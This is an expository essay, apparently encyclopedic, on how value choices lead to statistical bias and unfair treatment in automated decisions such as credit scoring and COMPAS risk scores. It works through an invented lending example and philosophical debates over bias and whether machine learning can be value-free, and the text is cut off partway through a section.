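# Values, Bias and Unfairness in Automated Decision Making

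## Automated decisions and the three ideas at issue

Automated decision making is the use of computer systems to decide things about people, or to advise those who decide. Banks use it in lending, employers in hiring, hospitals in choosing patients for extra care, and American courts in deciding whom to release before trial. Most of these systems work by prediction. A program finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to estimate how a new case will turn out. A person or another program then acts on the estimate.

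The debate over whether such systems treat people fairly depends on three ideas. The first, a value commitment, is a judgment about what matters, or how much, that guides a choice in building or using a system. For example, a lender makes a value commitment by deciding that one bad loan is as serious as losing four good customers. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) find choices that call for value judgments throughout development, from the first vague aim to the finished model, including some choices that look innocuous.

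Statistical bias is the difference between what an estimate gives on average and the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E[…] is the average over many repetitions of the same procedure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the unbiased case with a ruler. A single reading of a person's height can be wrong because the ruler tilts or is misread, but with a sound ruler the average of many readings approaches the true height. A ruler with its first centimetre worn away adds a centimetre to every reading, and averaging more readings does not remove that error. "Bias" has other senses, such as prejudice, but the statistical sense does not imply blame.

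Unfair treatment is harder to define because people disagree about what fairness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two kinds of complaint. Comparative complaints are that someone fared worse than another person in a relevantly similar case. Other complaints are that someone fared worse than she should have, regardless of how others fared.

The question is how value commitments lead to statistical bias, and how statistical bias leads to unfair treatment. Neither step is automatic. Fazelpour and Danks reject the view, held by some, that an algorithm is a value-free mathematical object and that only its use can be judged morally. They also warn against equating statistical bias with unfairness, since a statistically biased system may wrong nobody and an unbiased one may still be morally unacceptable.

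### From a goal to a decision

Every automated decision system starts from somebody's goal. A bank may want profit, and a court system may want fewer people in jail before trial without more crime. The court's two aims conflict, and Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that more data will not resolve such conflicts. The bank must also decide which options to consider for each applicant. Researchers usually reduce these to granting or denying the loan, although a lender could offer a longer loan at lower interest. A test of whether the bank grants and denies loans fairly won't reveal that it left out a better option.

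The bank wants to lend to creditworthy people. Creditworthiness is a construct, a quality that the decision maker cares about but usually cannot observe directly. Teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending are also constructs. Builders cannot train a program on a quality that nobody has observed, so they choose a label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the construct.

Even in an established field like credit scoring, model builders have to decide what to use as the label. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), American firms at the time defined a "bad" account as one with a delinquency of at least ninety days or something comparably serious, such as a bankruptcy, and model builders typically watched for trouble over 18 to 24 months. A borrower who fell eighty days behind and then caught up did not meet that definition. In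 criminal justice, the gap between label and construct is wider. For COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, reoffending means a new arrest within two years, as Jacobs and Wallach note. This definition misses people who commit crimes but escape arrest, and it includes innocent people whom the police arrest.

The system bases its estimate on features, which are facts about the person. Builders of credit scores call them characteristics. According to the Federal Reserve, they could compute hundreds from a credit file but typically kept eight to fifteen, and a person's record of paying on time contributed most to the prediction. American law forbids lenders to use race, sex, religion or marital status in a score. A score can still include a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one, as a postcode can for race.

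The builders then train a model, which means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the labels of past cases as closely as possible. The usual model in credit scoring is logistic regression. If p is the probability that a person repays, x₁, x₂ and so on are her features, and the w's are the weights, the model takes the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where b is a constant. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so each feature pushes those odds up or down by an amount that the past cases determine. In a finished credit score this comes down to points: each answer earns a fixed number, and the applicant's score is the sum. Builders traditionally wanted at least 1,500 bad accounts in the sample, and they held some cases back to test the result on people whom the model had not yet met.

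Training fits the model to the label, not to the construct the label is meant to measure. If the label is flawed, more data only makes the model better at predicting the flawed label, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes.

The system produces a score, which is its estimate for one person. In theoretical work the score is a probability between 0 and 1. Lenders rescale it, and the most common version of the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, runs from 300 to 850. According to the Federal Reserve, about 40 per cent of new accounts that went to people scoring below 520 turned bad, against less than 1 per cent for people at 760 or above. The pattern is strong, but most accounts in the lowest band still did not turn bad. If the people a lender turns away resemble those borrowers, refusing the whole band means refusing more good customers than bad ones.

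To act on a score, the lender needs a threshold above which it treats a person one way and below which it treats her another. This threshold does not come from the data. *Classification*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard result. If lending to a defaulter costs as much as refusing a good borrower, the lender minimises its costs by predicting repayment whenever the probability of repayment exceeds one half. If lending to a defaulter costs more, the threshold should be higher. American lenders each set their own threshold to suit their business strategy and appetite for risk.

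The last step is the decision, which need not follow automatically from the score. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying may be worth lending to at one interest rate but not at another. Some lenders let a loan officer make the final decision, and a judge who sees a risk score can disregard it. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue that a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. They therefore consider fairness a property of the whole system, meaning the prediction together with the decision rule, and think it misleading to call a prediction model fair or unfair by itself. On their account, COMPAS scores do not discriminate against anyone until judges use them.

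*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) places the common origin of unfairness much earlier, in the training data. It treats most learning methods as neutral and locates the problem in the data since the recorded decisions may already reflect discrimination. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns where a fault originates and the other where it begins to harm people. A fault can enter through a training label and harm no one until a loan officer refuses an application. Scantamburlo and colleagues themselves hold the model's builders responsible for giving the decision maker the information needed to act fairly.

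### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 600 in each group would repay a loan. The lender's records are correct for group A, but they wrongly list 100 of group B's 600 good borrowers as defaulters. A system trained on these records approves 600 people in A and 500 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
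| Would truly repay | 600 | 600 |
| Recorded as repayers | 600 | 500 |
| Approved by the system | 600 | 500 |
| Approved, recorded as repayers | 480 | 400 |
| Approved, recorded as defaulters | 120 | 100 |

The numbers are invented, but this kind of fault is real. Mitchell and colleagues describe how some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banking institutions. These measures understate how much members of immigrant communities have repaid, because those communities have, at least historically, borrowed and lent more informally. More ordinary errors also occur because reporting to the American credit agencies is voluntary, and the agencies sometimes have to match items to people's files without a reliable Social Security number.

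The example simplifies lending by giving the lender an outcome for everyone, including the people it refuses. A real lender learns only whether the people who got loans repaid them. This simplification makes the arithmetic easier to follow and isolates the wrong labels in group B from the other faults in real data.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In group A it is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60. In group B the true rate is also 0.60, but the recorded rate is 0.50. Whether that gap is statistical bias depends on its cause. A single batch of records could be 100 repayers short by chance, and the next batch might err the other way. In this example, however, the lender's record-keeping causes the same error each time. The estimate of group B's base rate therefore averages 0.50, which is ten percentage points too low, and its bias is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. Having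 ten times as many applicants would not change this bias.

### The error table

Comparing the system's decisions with the outcomes shows how well it does. In this example, "positive" means "will repay", so approving someone is a positive prediction. These are the four possible combinations of decision and outcome for group A.

| Group A | Repays | Defaults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 true positives | 120 false positives | 600 |
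| Refused | 120 false negatives | 280 true negatives | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The true positives are borrowers who get loans and repay them, and the true negatives are applicants whom the lender refuses and who would have defaulted. The 120 false positives get loans and fail to repay them, which costs the lender money and can also hurt the borrowers by damaging their credit records. The 120 false negatives are applicants whom the lender refuses but who would have repaid. The lender loses the interest they would have paid, but most of the harm falls on the applicants.

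Counts like these are hard to compare between groups with different sizes or base rates, so people turn them into rates, and the choice of denominator matters a great deal. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system marks as positive. Of the 600 people in group A who repay, 480 get loans, so the rate is 480/600 = 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system marks as positive. Of the 400 people in group A who default, 120 get loans, so the rate is 120/400 = 0.30. The remaining 0.70 is the true negative rate.

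It is easy to divide those 120 people by the 600 approvals instead, which gives 0.20. That is the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that turn out wrong. Its complement is the positive predictive value, the share that turn out right, which is 480/600 = 0.80. This equals the true positive rate only because the lender approves exactly as many people in group A as repay. If it had approved 500, of whom 430 repaid, the positive predictive value would have been 0.86 and the true positive rate about 0.72.

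Mitchell and colleagues connect the two ways of dividing with two points of view. An applicant who would repay wants to know how often people like her get the loan, which is the true positive rate. The lender can't divide applicants by whether they repay, because that hasn't happened yet. It knows only whom it approved, and it wants to know how many of them will repay.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the outcome, here (480 + 280)/1,000 = 0.76. It isn't very informative alone, since a lender who approved everyone in group A would score 0.60 without looking at any applications. *Classification* gives the more extreme example of a program that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic, which is nearly always right but useless for judging risk. The true and false positive rates together are more informative. A lottery that handed out 600 loans at random would on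 average give loans to 60 per cent of the repayers and 60 per cent of the defaulters, while the system gives them to 80 per cent of the repayers and 30 per cent of the defaulters.

Raising the threshold reduces both the share of defaulters who get loans and the share of repayers who do, and lowering it increases both. Plotting the two rates for every possible threshold gives an ROC curve, and setting a threshold means picking a point on that curve. The lender can get a better set of points only by improving the score.

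In crime prediction the same table means something different, because "positive" there means "will reoffend". A false positive is a person the system wrongly marks as a future offender, and a judge who relies on the score may keep that person in jail. A false negative is a person who goes free and commits another crime. A high false positive rate, which is lenient towards loan applicants, is therefore harsh towards defendants.

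## What counts as bias

Statisticians measure bias by comparing an estimate with the truth, but people who call a referee, newspaper or hiring panel biased seldom mean this. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) covers all of these uses by defining bias as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral, legal or social, and a system can deviate from one standard while meeting another. Fazelpour and Danks add that the deviation must be systematic, which rules out one-off mistakes.

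Under this definition, nobody can say whether a system is biased without naming a standard. In the lending example, where faulty records understate how many people in group B repay, whether the lender's system is biased depends on the standard it is compared with.

| Standard | Group B compared with the standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's own records | Estimated repayment rate 0.50, recorded rate 0.50 | Unbiased |
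| What borrowers would truly do | Estimated repayment rate 0.50, true rate 0.60 | Biased by −0.10 |
| Equal approval rates | 0.50 approved in group B, 0.60 in group A | Biased against group B |

An engineer who tested the system only against the lender's records would find nothing wrong with its estimate for group B.

The right standard depends partly on what a system is for. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that learns only from traffic in Pittsburgh. What it learns may be statistically unbiased for Pittsburgh but badly biased for the United States as a whole. Statistics can't supply a moral standard. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the general population. Judging whether either deviation is a moral bias requires a view about how jobs ought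 to be distributed, as well as facts about how people came to hold them. Danks and London think the numbers may be better evidence of discrimination in engineering than in speech and language pathology, because employers have a history of discriminating against women but not against men.

Sometimes a developer can meet one standard only by departing from another. If a feature predicts well but the law forbids its use, the developer can meet the legal standard only by leaving the feature out, which makes the system deviate from the statistical standard. Danks and London also describe a program for allocating healthcare in a population whose present state is unjust. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that reflect the distribution they want instead of the existing one, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

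Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that "deviation from a standard" is too broad a definition of bias. Every crime would count as a bias, since it deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, and so would an athlete's failure at a try-out. Fazelpour and Danks's requirement that the deviation be "systematic" excludes the athlete who fails once, but not a career burglar, who breaks the law systematically without being biased.

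### Norms and symmetry

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), starts from a similar idea but counts as bias only systematic departures from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A genuine norm is one that people really ought to follow, not just a convention or a statistical average. It may concern morality, belief or practical choice. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, illustrates the account with a woman who applies to study mathematics. An evaluator who disregards her exceptional grades departs from the norm of believing what the evidence supports, while one who won't consider her because he does not respect women departs from a moral norm.

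Kelly's account explains why people who disagree often call each other biased. People judge opinions by the norms they accept, so their own opinions usually seem unbiased to them and their opponents' opinions seem biased. Psychologists call the tendency to think oneself less biased than others the bias blind spot.

Kelly's account also covers some systematic errors that people wouldn't ordinarily call biases. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" makes a systematic mistake, but nobody would call him biased. One critic imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it to both teams equally often. He is incompetent and departs from the rules in a regular pattern, but he favours neither team. Kelly accepts that his account does not give necessary and sufficient conditions for bias. He offers it as an explication, which tidies up a concept while keeping what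 is theoretically important.

He also observes that typical biases break a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. This explains the case of the referee, who breaks the rules but treats the teams alike. In the lending example, if the lender's records had misclassified 100 good borrowers in each group, both estimates would have a statistical bias of −0.10. The lender would be refusing creditworthy people in both groups but would not be favouring either group.

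Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which implies criticism, from a non-pejorative sense, which implies only departure from some relevant standard of symmetry. A coin that lands heads more often than tails, for example, is biased in the non-pejorative sense. Kelly uses the distinction to defend his account against counterexamples and to answer sceptics about the external world, to whom he concedes that we are biased against their hypotheses. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction does not support Kelly's argument in either case, and doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly refuses to treat every non-evaluative use of the word as a misuse.

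Statisticians don't need to settle this dispute, since their formula defines what they mean by "bias" even if the word means something else in ordinary English. The dispute matters more when they talk to the public, because if Berker is right, a statistician who says that an estimate is biased will sound as if she is accusing somebody.

*The Importance of Being Partial* (Johnson and Antony, 2022), by contrast, treats bias as neutral from the start. Evidence nearly always fits more than one conclusion, and Johnson defines a bias by its function, as whatever regularly leads a mind or a program to one of them. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is why people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps or hollows. Inductive bias in machine learning is another example.

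Johnson's account of bias applies easily to programs. She imagines three evaluators who reject the same woman from mathematics programmes. The first has written books claiming that women are worse at abstract thinking, the second sincerely professes equality but finds her somehow unsuitable, and the third is a program trained on the careers of past students. All three move from "woman" to "unsuitable", so Johnson holds that they share a bias, although only the first would admit to the belief behind it. On her account, whether a bias is harmful is a separate question. Kelly replies that many standard cases of bias involve no gap in the evidence, as when a referee plainly sees a foul but ignores it because his favourite team committed it.

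Waters and Honenberger take over Kelly's idea of symmetry and use it for good and bad biases alike. For them, a bias is a violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. They sort most biases in AI into three classes:

- An error bias is a mismatch between a model and what it represents, such as the lender's underestimate for group B.
- An inequality bias is a difference in how a system treats members of different groups, such as the lender's unequal approval rates.
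- A process bias is a gap between how a system reasons and an ideal such as logic or probability theory. A loan officer who judges the risk of default by whichever bad loan he remembers most easily has a process bias.

Correcting the lender's records would remove both the error bias and the inequality bias, because the two groups actually repay at the same rate. If group B's true repayment rate were 0.50, though, the estimate would be accurate and the approval rates would still differ. Waters and Honenberger think some unequal treatment is right. For example, a financial questionnaire that asks American citizens about their green cards ignores a difference that matters. They recommend that anyone who alleges bias say which symmetry the system breaks and whether breaking it is undesirable.

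That is good advice, but the phrase "relevant in the context" leaves open which symmetries are relevant. A lender may think applicants with equal scores should get equal treatment, while a campaigner may think groups should get loans at equal rates. The concept of symmetry gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Applying a standard and choosing one

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick distinguished two levels of bias. First-level bias is applying an existing standard unevenly, as when a banker lends to members of one group at once but asks members of another for their latest payslip. Second-level bias lies in the choice of the standard, as when a banker demands payslips from everybody because he expects the demand to keep one group out. A check for uneven treatment would not detect this second bias, because the banker treats all applicants identically.

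Nozick's example was graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a much lower overall admission rate than men, but when Bickel and colleagues examined the figures in 1975, they found that individual departments admitted women and men at about the same rates. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Nozick asked why those departments had so few places. If the university had kept them small because so many women applied to them, the admissions committees could have been fair within an unfair arrangement. He offered this only as a possibility. Testing it would require studying how the university divided its money among departments, because admission rates don't show why those departments were small.

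Later work on automated decisions divides each level again according to intention. The result is discrimination if somebody means to exclude certain people, and arbitrariness otherwise. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and measure oxygen in the blood, are an example of first-level arbitrariness. They overestimate oxygen levels more often in Black patients than in white patients, although hospitals use the same device on everyone and nobody designed it to do this. Explaining how such a system works can help, since people who did not intend an uneven result may correct it when they learn of it, but it would do little to change the mind of a banker who wants that result.

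Second-level arbitrariness is probably common in automated systems, because developers tend to use whatever data already exist and reuse components from earlier projects without considering alternatives. It is hard to detect because no one intends to exclude anybody, and the finished system may apply its standard consistently. Whether exclusion is intended also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. A prudent lender deliberately chooses standards that exclude people who can't repay, and few would object to that.

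### Where bias comes from and who is responsible

An older classification, by Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), sorts biases into three types by their origin. It covers bias "of moral import", meaning unfair discrimination, rather than bias in the neutral statistical sense. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias arises from the technology, for instance when a small screen hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears when the people using a finished system have abilities, or use it in ways, that its designers did not expect, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

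Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, finds these types too coarse. Her example is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detects bumps during car journeys and reports their location, so that a city can decide which roads to repair. Smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods than in poor ones, so the app failed to make the allocation of repairs fairer. The failure could be preexisting bias, because the phones were unequally distributed. It could be technical bias, because the app needs hardware that only some phones have. It could also be emergent bias, because the designers expected users to have phones that many people did not own.

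Stinson proposes asking separately where in a system a bias occurs and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. A skewed dataset doesn't show that the people who collected it behaved badly. They may have knowingly taken an unreasonable risk (recklessness), failed to notice a risk they should have noticed (negligence), or done nothing wrong.

In one of Stinson's cases, the discrimination is hard to blame on the data. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was accurate, and "correcting" it would have meant changing people's surnames. The same rule can be harmless in a different task. Stinson recalls supervising a university examination where the last alphabetical group filled its own hall. All but one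 of about eighty students there were Asian, but they had the same desks and lighting as everybody else, so the sorting deprived no one of anything.

### Whether "biased" should mean "unfair"

Since the same rule can be harmless or harmful, one option is to keep the word "bias" neutral and argue about unfairness separately. Lindloff and Siegert (2025) do this in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, whose subtitle contains the phrase "biased models are fair models". They point out that engineers already use the word for something harmless. In a neural network, "bias" is a constant added to the weighted inputs, like the b in the credit-scoring formula, and it only shifts the point at which the output changes.

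Lindloff and Siegert mainly argue that treating everybody alike can be unfair. They imagine a single school curriculum designed with data on every child in the world, which would still serve a disabled or selectively mute child badly. They therefore contrast fairness with discrimination, which they define as distinguishing between people on grounds irrelevant to the outcome. Distinguishing on relevant grounds can be a "good" bias. This shows that some unequal treatment is fair, a more modest conclusion than their subtitle suggests.

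Relevance to the outcome is also a doubtful test of fairness. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, and they are in fact less likely to repay. Each factor is relevant to repayment, so the algorithm does not discriminate under Lindloff and Siegert's test. Others would call it biased because it adds to an inequality that injustice created.

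Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, worry about the neutral sense of "bias" taking over. They accept that separating the word's meanings can help people identify harms, but it can also weaken the word in public calls for justice, and companies can exploit the technical distinctions to avoid answering for what their systems do. A company accused of racial bias might reply, correctly, that every model has some kind of bias. Edenberg and Wood also object that statistical bias is a poor definition of unfairness because it ignores injustice already present in the data. However, they don't think moral language solves the problem. Designing systems for justice covers a wider range of harms, but people then have to agree on what justice requires, and they may repeat the disputes that already divide researchers on fairness.

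*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses that disagreement to argue against the usual moralised definitions of bias. According to the paper, calling an algorithm biased in policy, institutional guidelines or activism is also a demand that somebody repair it, compensate people or stop using it in some cases. People who exert power over others may make such moral demands only if no one could reasonably disagree with them, since otherwise they are imposing their will. The usual definitions assume that justice requires some form of equality, and that anyone who contributes to an unjust situation acts wrongly. Reasonable people dispute both assumptions, so the paper concludes that activists and officials should not impose these definitions on others.

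Two people disagree reasonably only if they have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. The test is this strict because a looser one would rule out most legislation. According to the paper, some vaccine mandates and carbon taxes pass. The paper's own definition counts an algorithm as biased exactly when one can publicly justify the claim that using it would wrongfully create unjust inequalities or deepen existing ones.

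Under this definition, oddly, an algorithm could worsen a real injustice and still not be biased, just because reasonable people disagreed about whether the situation was unjust. The requirement also constrains only those who make moral demands. It applies to a campaigner who tells the bank to change its algorithm, but not to the bank, which has considerable power over applicants but makes no moral demands of them.

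The argument is more convincing as a reason to choose one's words carefully. People can still describe an algorithm's errors, as long as they do not imply a demand. For example, someone who rejects every egalitarian theory of justice can accept the statement "The estimate for group B is ten percentage points too low." The paper replies that listeners will hear an accusation in the word "biased" whatever the speaker intends. They probably will, but a speaker can avoid the misunderstanding by stating the standard and how far the algorithm departs from it, and can still use the word in its neutral sense.

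One objection from economics is that most definitions of algorithmic bias, even those that look neutral, measure departure from the decision maker's own goal, usually profit, and so tend to serve the decision maker. By such a definition, a lender is biased if it turns away profitable borrowers from group B. It becomes unbiased if it corrects its records and lends to exactly those people who will make it money, however badly the people it refuses may fare. The apparent conflict between fairness and profit then disappears, which is unsurprising if the lender's goal supplied the definition of fairness. The proposed remedy is to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. The objection fits definitions based on accurate prediction better than it fits a demand for equal approval rates, because equal rates can cost a lender money.

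Bias can still be measured objectively. Once someone chooses to compare the lender's estimate for group B with what its borrowers would actually do, the difference is −0.10, regardless of anyone's views about banks or justice. Values guide the choice of that comparison, and a further value judgment is needed to decide whether the gap calls for a remedy.

An auditor's choice of standard affects only the verdict on a lending program, but a developer's choice can affect who gets a loan, because developers almost always tune a program to do well by some measure of success. Fazelpour and Danks point out that this makes disagreement about values harder to manage in algorithms than in politics. People with different values can sometimes support the same policy, but different values almost always lead to different objectives for a program. For example, a university that cares most about keeping as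 many students as possible would end up with a different model from one that cares most about students who were unlikely to succeed, even if both started from the same records.

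## Whether learning from data requires value judgments

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that no learning algorithm used for real decisions could be value-free, even in principle. She sets aside prejudiced data and commercial pressure on engineers, and claims that even a superhuman engineer immune to such pressure would have to rely on values. Someone could disagree with her and still accept that choosing a goal involves values. A university that sets out to keep as many students as possible, for example, has made a value commitment before its program learns anything, but finding patterns in records can look like a neutral, technical job once people have chosen the goal. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40 per cent of people thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58 per cent thought that programs would always reflect it.

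The argument has three premises:

1. Data alone never determine a conclusion about new cases.
2. A learning method therefore needs criteria, which the data do not supply, for choosing among the conclusions that fit.
3. Nobody can cleanly separate these criteria from social and political values.

If the premises are true, social values are part of how a program learns, as well as part of how people use it.

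### The gap between data and conclusions

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines theory, meaning that more than one theory always fits the evidence. For example, a lender's records might cover only borrowers earning under $20,000, all of whom defaulted, and borrowers earning over $40,000, all of whom repaid. A rule that predicts repayment above $25,000 fits these records perfectly, and so does one with a threshold of $35,000. So does a perverse rule that matches every recorded borrower but predicts that all future high earners will default. More records would eliminate some rules, but more than one would always remain.

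Inferences from past cases to new ones can go wrong. In the eighteenth century, David Hume raised a deeper problem, which is why past cases should support a prediction at all. They do so only if the world stays regular, and the obvious evidence for that is that it has been regular so far. Relying on that evidence already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

Learning programs bridge this gap because their builders give them an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours one generalisation from the data over another. Logistic regression assumes that each extra dollar of income shifts the log odds of repayment by the same amount. A program that copies the outcome of the most similar past borrower assumes instead that similar borrowers behave alike. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning cannot draw any inference without conceptual or theoretical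 resources, a claim that is hardly controversial. Johnson concludes that "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms", because no single set of assumptions suits every problem.

The controversy is over which criteria people may use to choose the assumptions. According to the value-free ideal, social and political values may influence which problems scientists study, but not whether they accept a conclusion. To decide that, scientists may use only epistemic values, the qualities that help a theory get at the truth. The usual list, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers, facing the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s, separated the discovery of an idea from its justification, and held that justification should rest only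 on reason and evidence. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who study science and values that the ideal is untenable, although defences of it still appear regularly.

An engineer who followed the ideal would choose between two models by asking which was simpler or more accurate, never which was better for society. Johnson thinks these two kinds of question can't be separated.

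### Two arguments from Longino

Her case draws on Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science whose rival list of criteria includes novelty, applicability to human needs, and "ontological heterogeneity", which means allowing for many different kinds of thing. Some of these conflict with Kuhn's criteria. For example, a new theory can't both agree with accepted theories and differ greatly from them.

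One of the two arguments Johnson finds in Longino's work, the justification argument, concerns the reasons for choosing one criterion over another. Feminist scientists may value novelty because they want to get away from theories that helped to keep women subordinate. People who are content with those theories will value consistency with them. Both choices rest on political views, so Johnson concludes that neither criterion is purely epistemic. A defender of the value-free ideal could insist on using only Kuhn's list, but would then have to justify that policy, and Johnson argues that any purely epistemic justification would be circular.

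The constitutive argument concerns the criteria themselves. What counts as simple depends on the society in which people use the word. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson argues that researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of patient, and that in a society that privileged men, this patient was male. Because of their preference for simplicity, the recommended dose reflected the existing hierarchy.

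The example also fits a less radical explanation. The assumption that one dose suited everybody was false, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test it. On this account, social values help explain why nobody did, but simplicity is still an epistemic criterion, which the researchers applied badly.

In machine learning, Johnson sees the same conflict when an engineer chooses between a simple model with a fixed number of weights and a more flexible one that allows for more variety. The engineer will probably have to defend either choice by mentioning the program's purpose and where people will use it, which are partly social matters.

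### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) gave another argument against the value-free ideal, one that does not depend on blurring the line between kinds of values. He argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be wrong. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a poison should demand much more confidence than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner dismissed weaker arguments, such as that scientists are only human or that choosing a research topic involves values, because critics could reply that those values lie outside scientific method.

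Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. Johnson applies the idea to a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent is annoying but tolerable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but it should be almost perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. To decide when to stop improving the program, the engineer must know what its mistakes would do to people as well as how accurate it is.

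Richard Jeffrey accepted that accepting a hypothesis requires values, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor may want the vaccine for children, and a vet may want it for pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is safe with probability 0.999. Let a safe dose be worth 1 to either patient, and let an infected dose cost 10,000 for a child and 100 for a monkey. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two decisions differ:

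child: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.001

monkey: 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

The doctor should refuse the vaccine and the vet should use it. A scientist who only accepted or rejected the hypothesis would mislead one of them, and adopting the strictest standard would still mislead the vet. If the scientist instead reports the hypothesis's probability, each can combine it with their own values to decide.

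This reply seems well suited to systems that output a score and leave the decision to someone else. The company behind the COMPAS risk scores describes five steps for managing a case and places the tool in the first, assessment. People then interpret the result, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. A judge might use a score to decide on bail, while an official might use the same score to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A mistake has different consequences in each case, and the program's builders control neither decision.

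Rudner had foreseen the objection. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, and that a person can have a degree of confidence without deciding to have it. But he admitted that his view had "great difficulties", which might be fatal. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

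Later philosophers have pressed both weaknesses. The simplest objection is that somebody has to produce the probability. A statistician who builds a complex model must choose among types of probability distribution, and each choice carries some risk of error. Babic argues in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* that degrees of confidence reflect how much a person minds one kind of error compared with another. That is a judgment about importance, although it concerns errors in belief and need not involve social values. Steele revives Rudner's answer in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist may hold a probability privately without choosing anything, but a scientist who advises a government must choose what to communicate and in what form.

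For scoring systems, Jeffrey's reply moves some value judgments from the builder to the user. But the reply only works if the user makes those judgments, and Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges and often widen disparities in sentencing. A builder who knows that users will follow the score must still take its errors into account. Johnson also points out that the reply doesn't cover programs that approve or refuse applicants automatically.

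### Reasons for an assumption

In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg replies to Johnson's argument from underdetermination. He objects that it makes every choice look like a disguised social value, whereas any machine learning textbook gives apparently epistemic reasons for preferring one method to another. He does not claim that learning algorithms are value-free.

He first asks what it means for a choice to involve values, using distinctions from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can cause a choice, or the choice can affect things people value. All applied machine learning trivially involves values in this causal sense, because somebody wanted the program and its errors have consequences. Values can also be reasons for a choice, and Ward separates motivating from justifying reasons. In her example, a politician votes for better healthcare for the elderly because he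 owns a nursing home company. Profit is his motivating reason, while the unmet needs of old people are a justifying reason, which supports the vote whether or not he cares about them.

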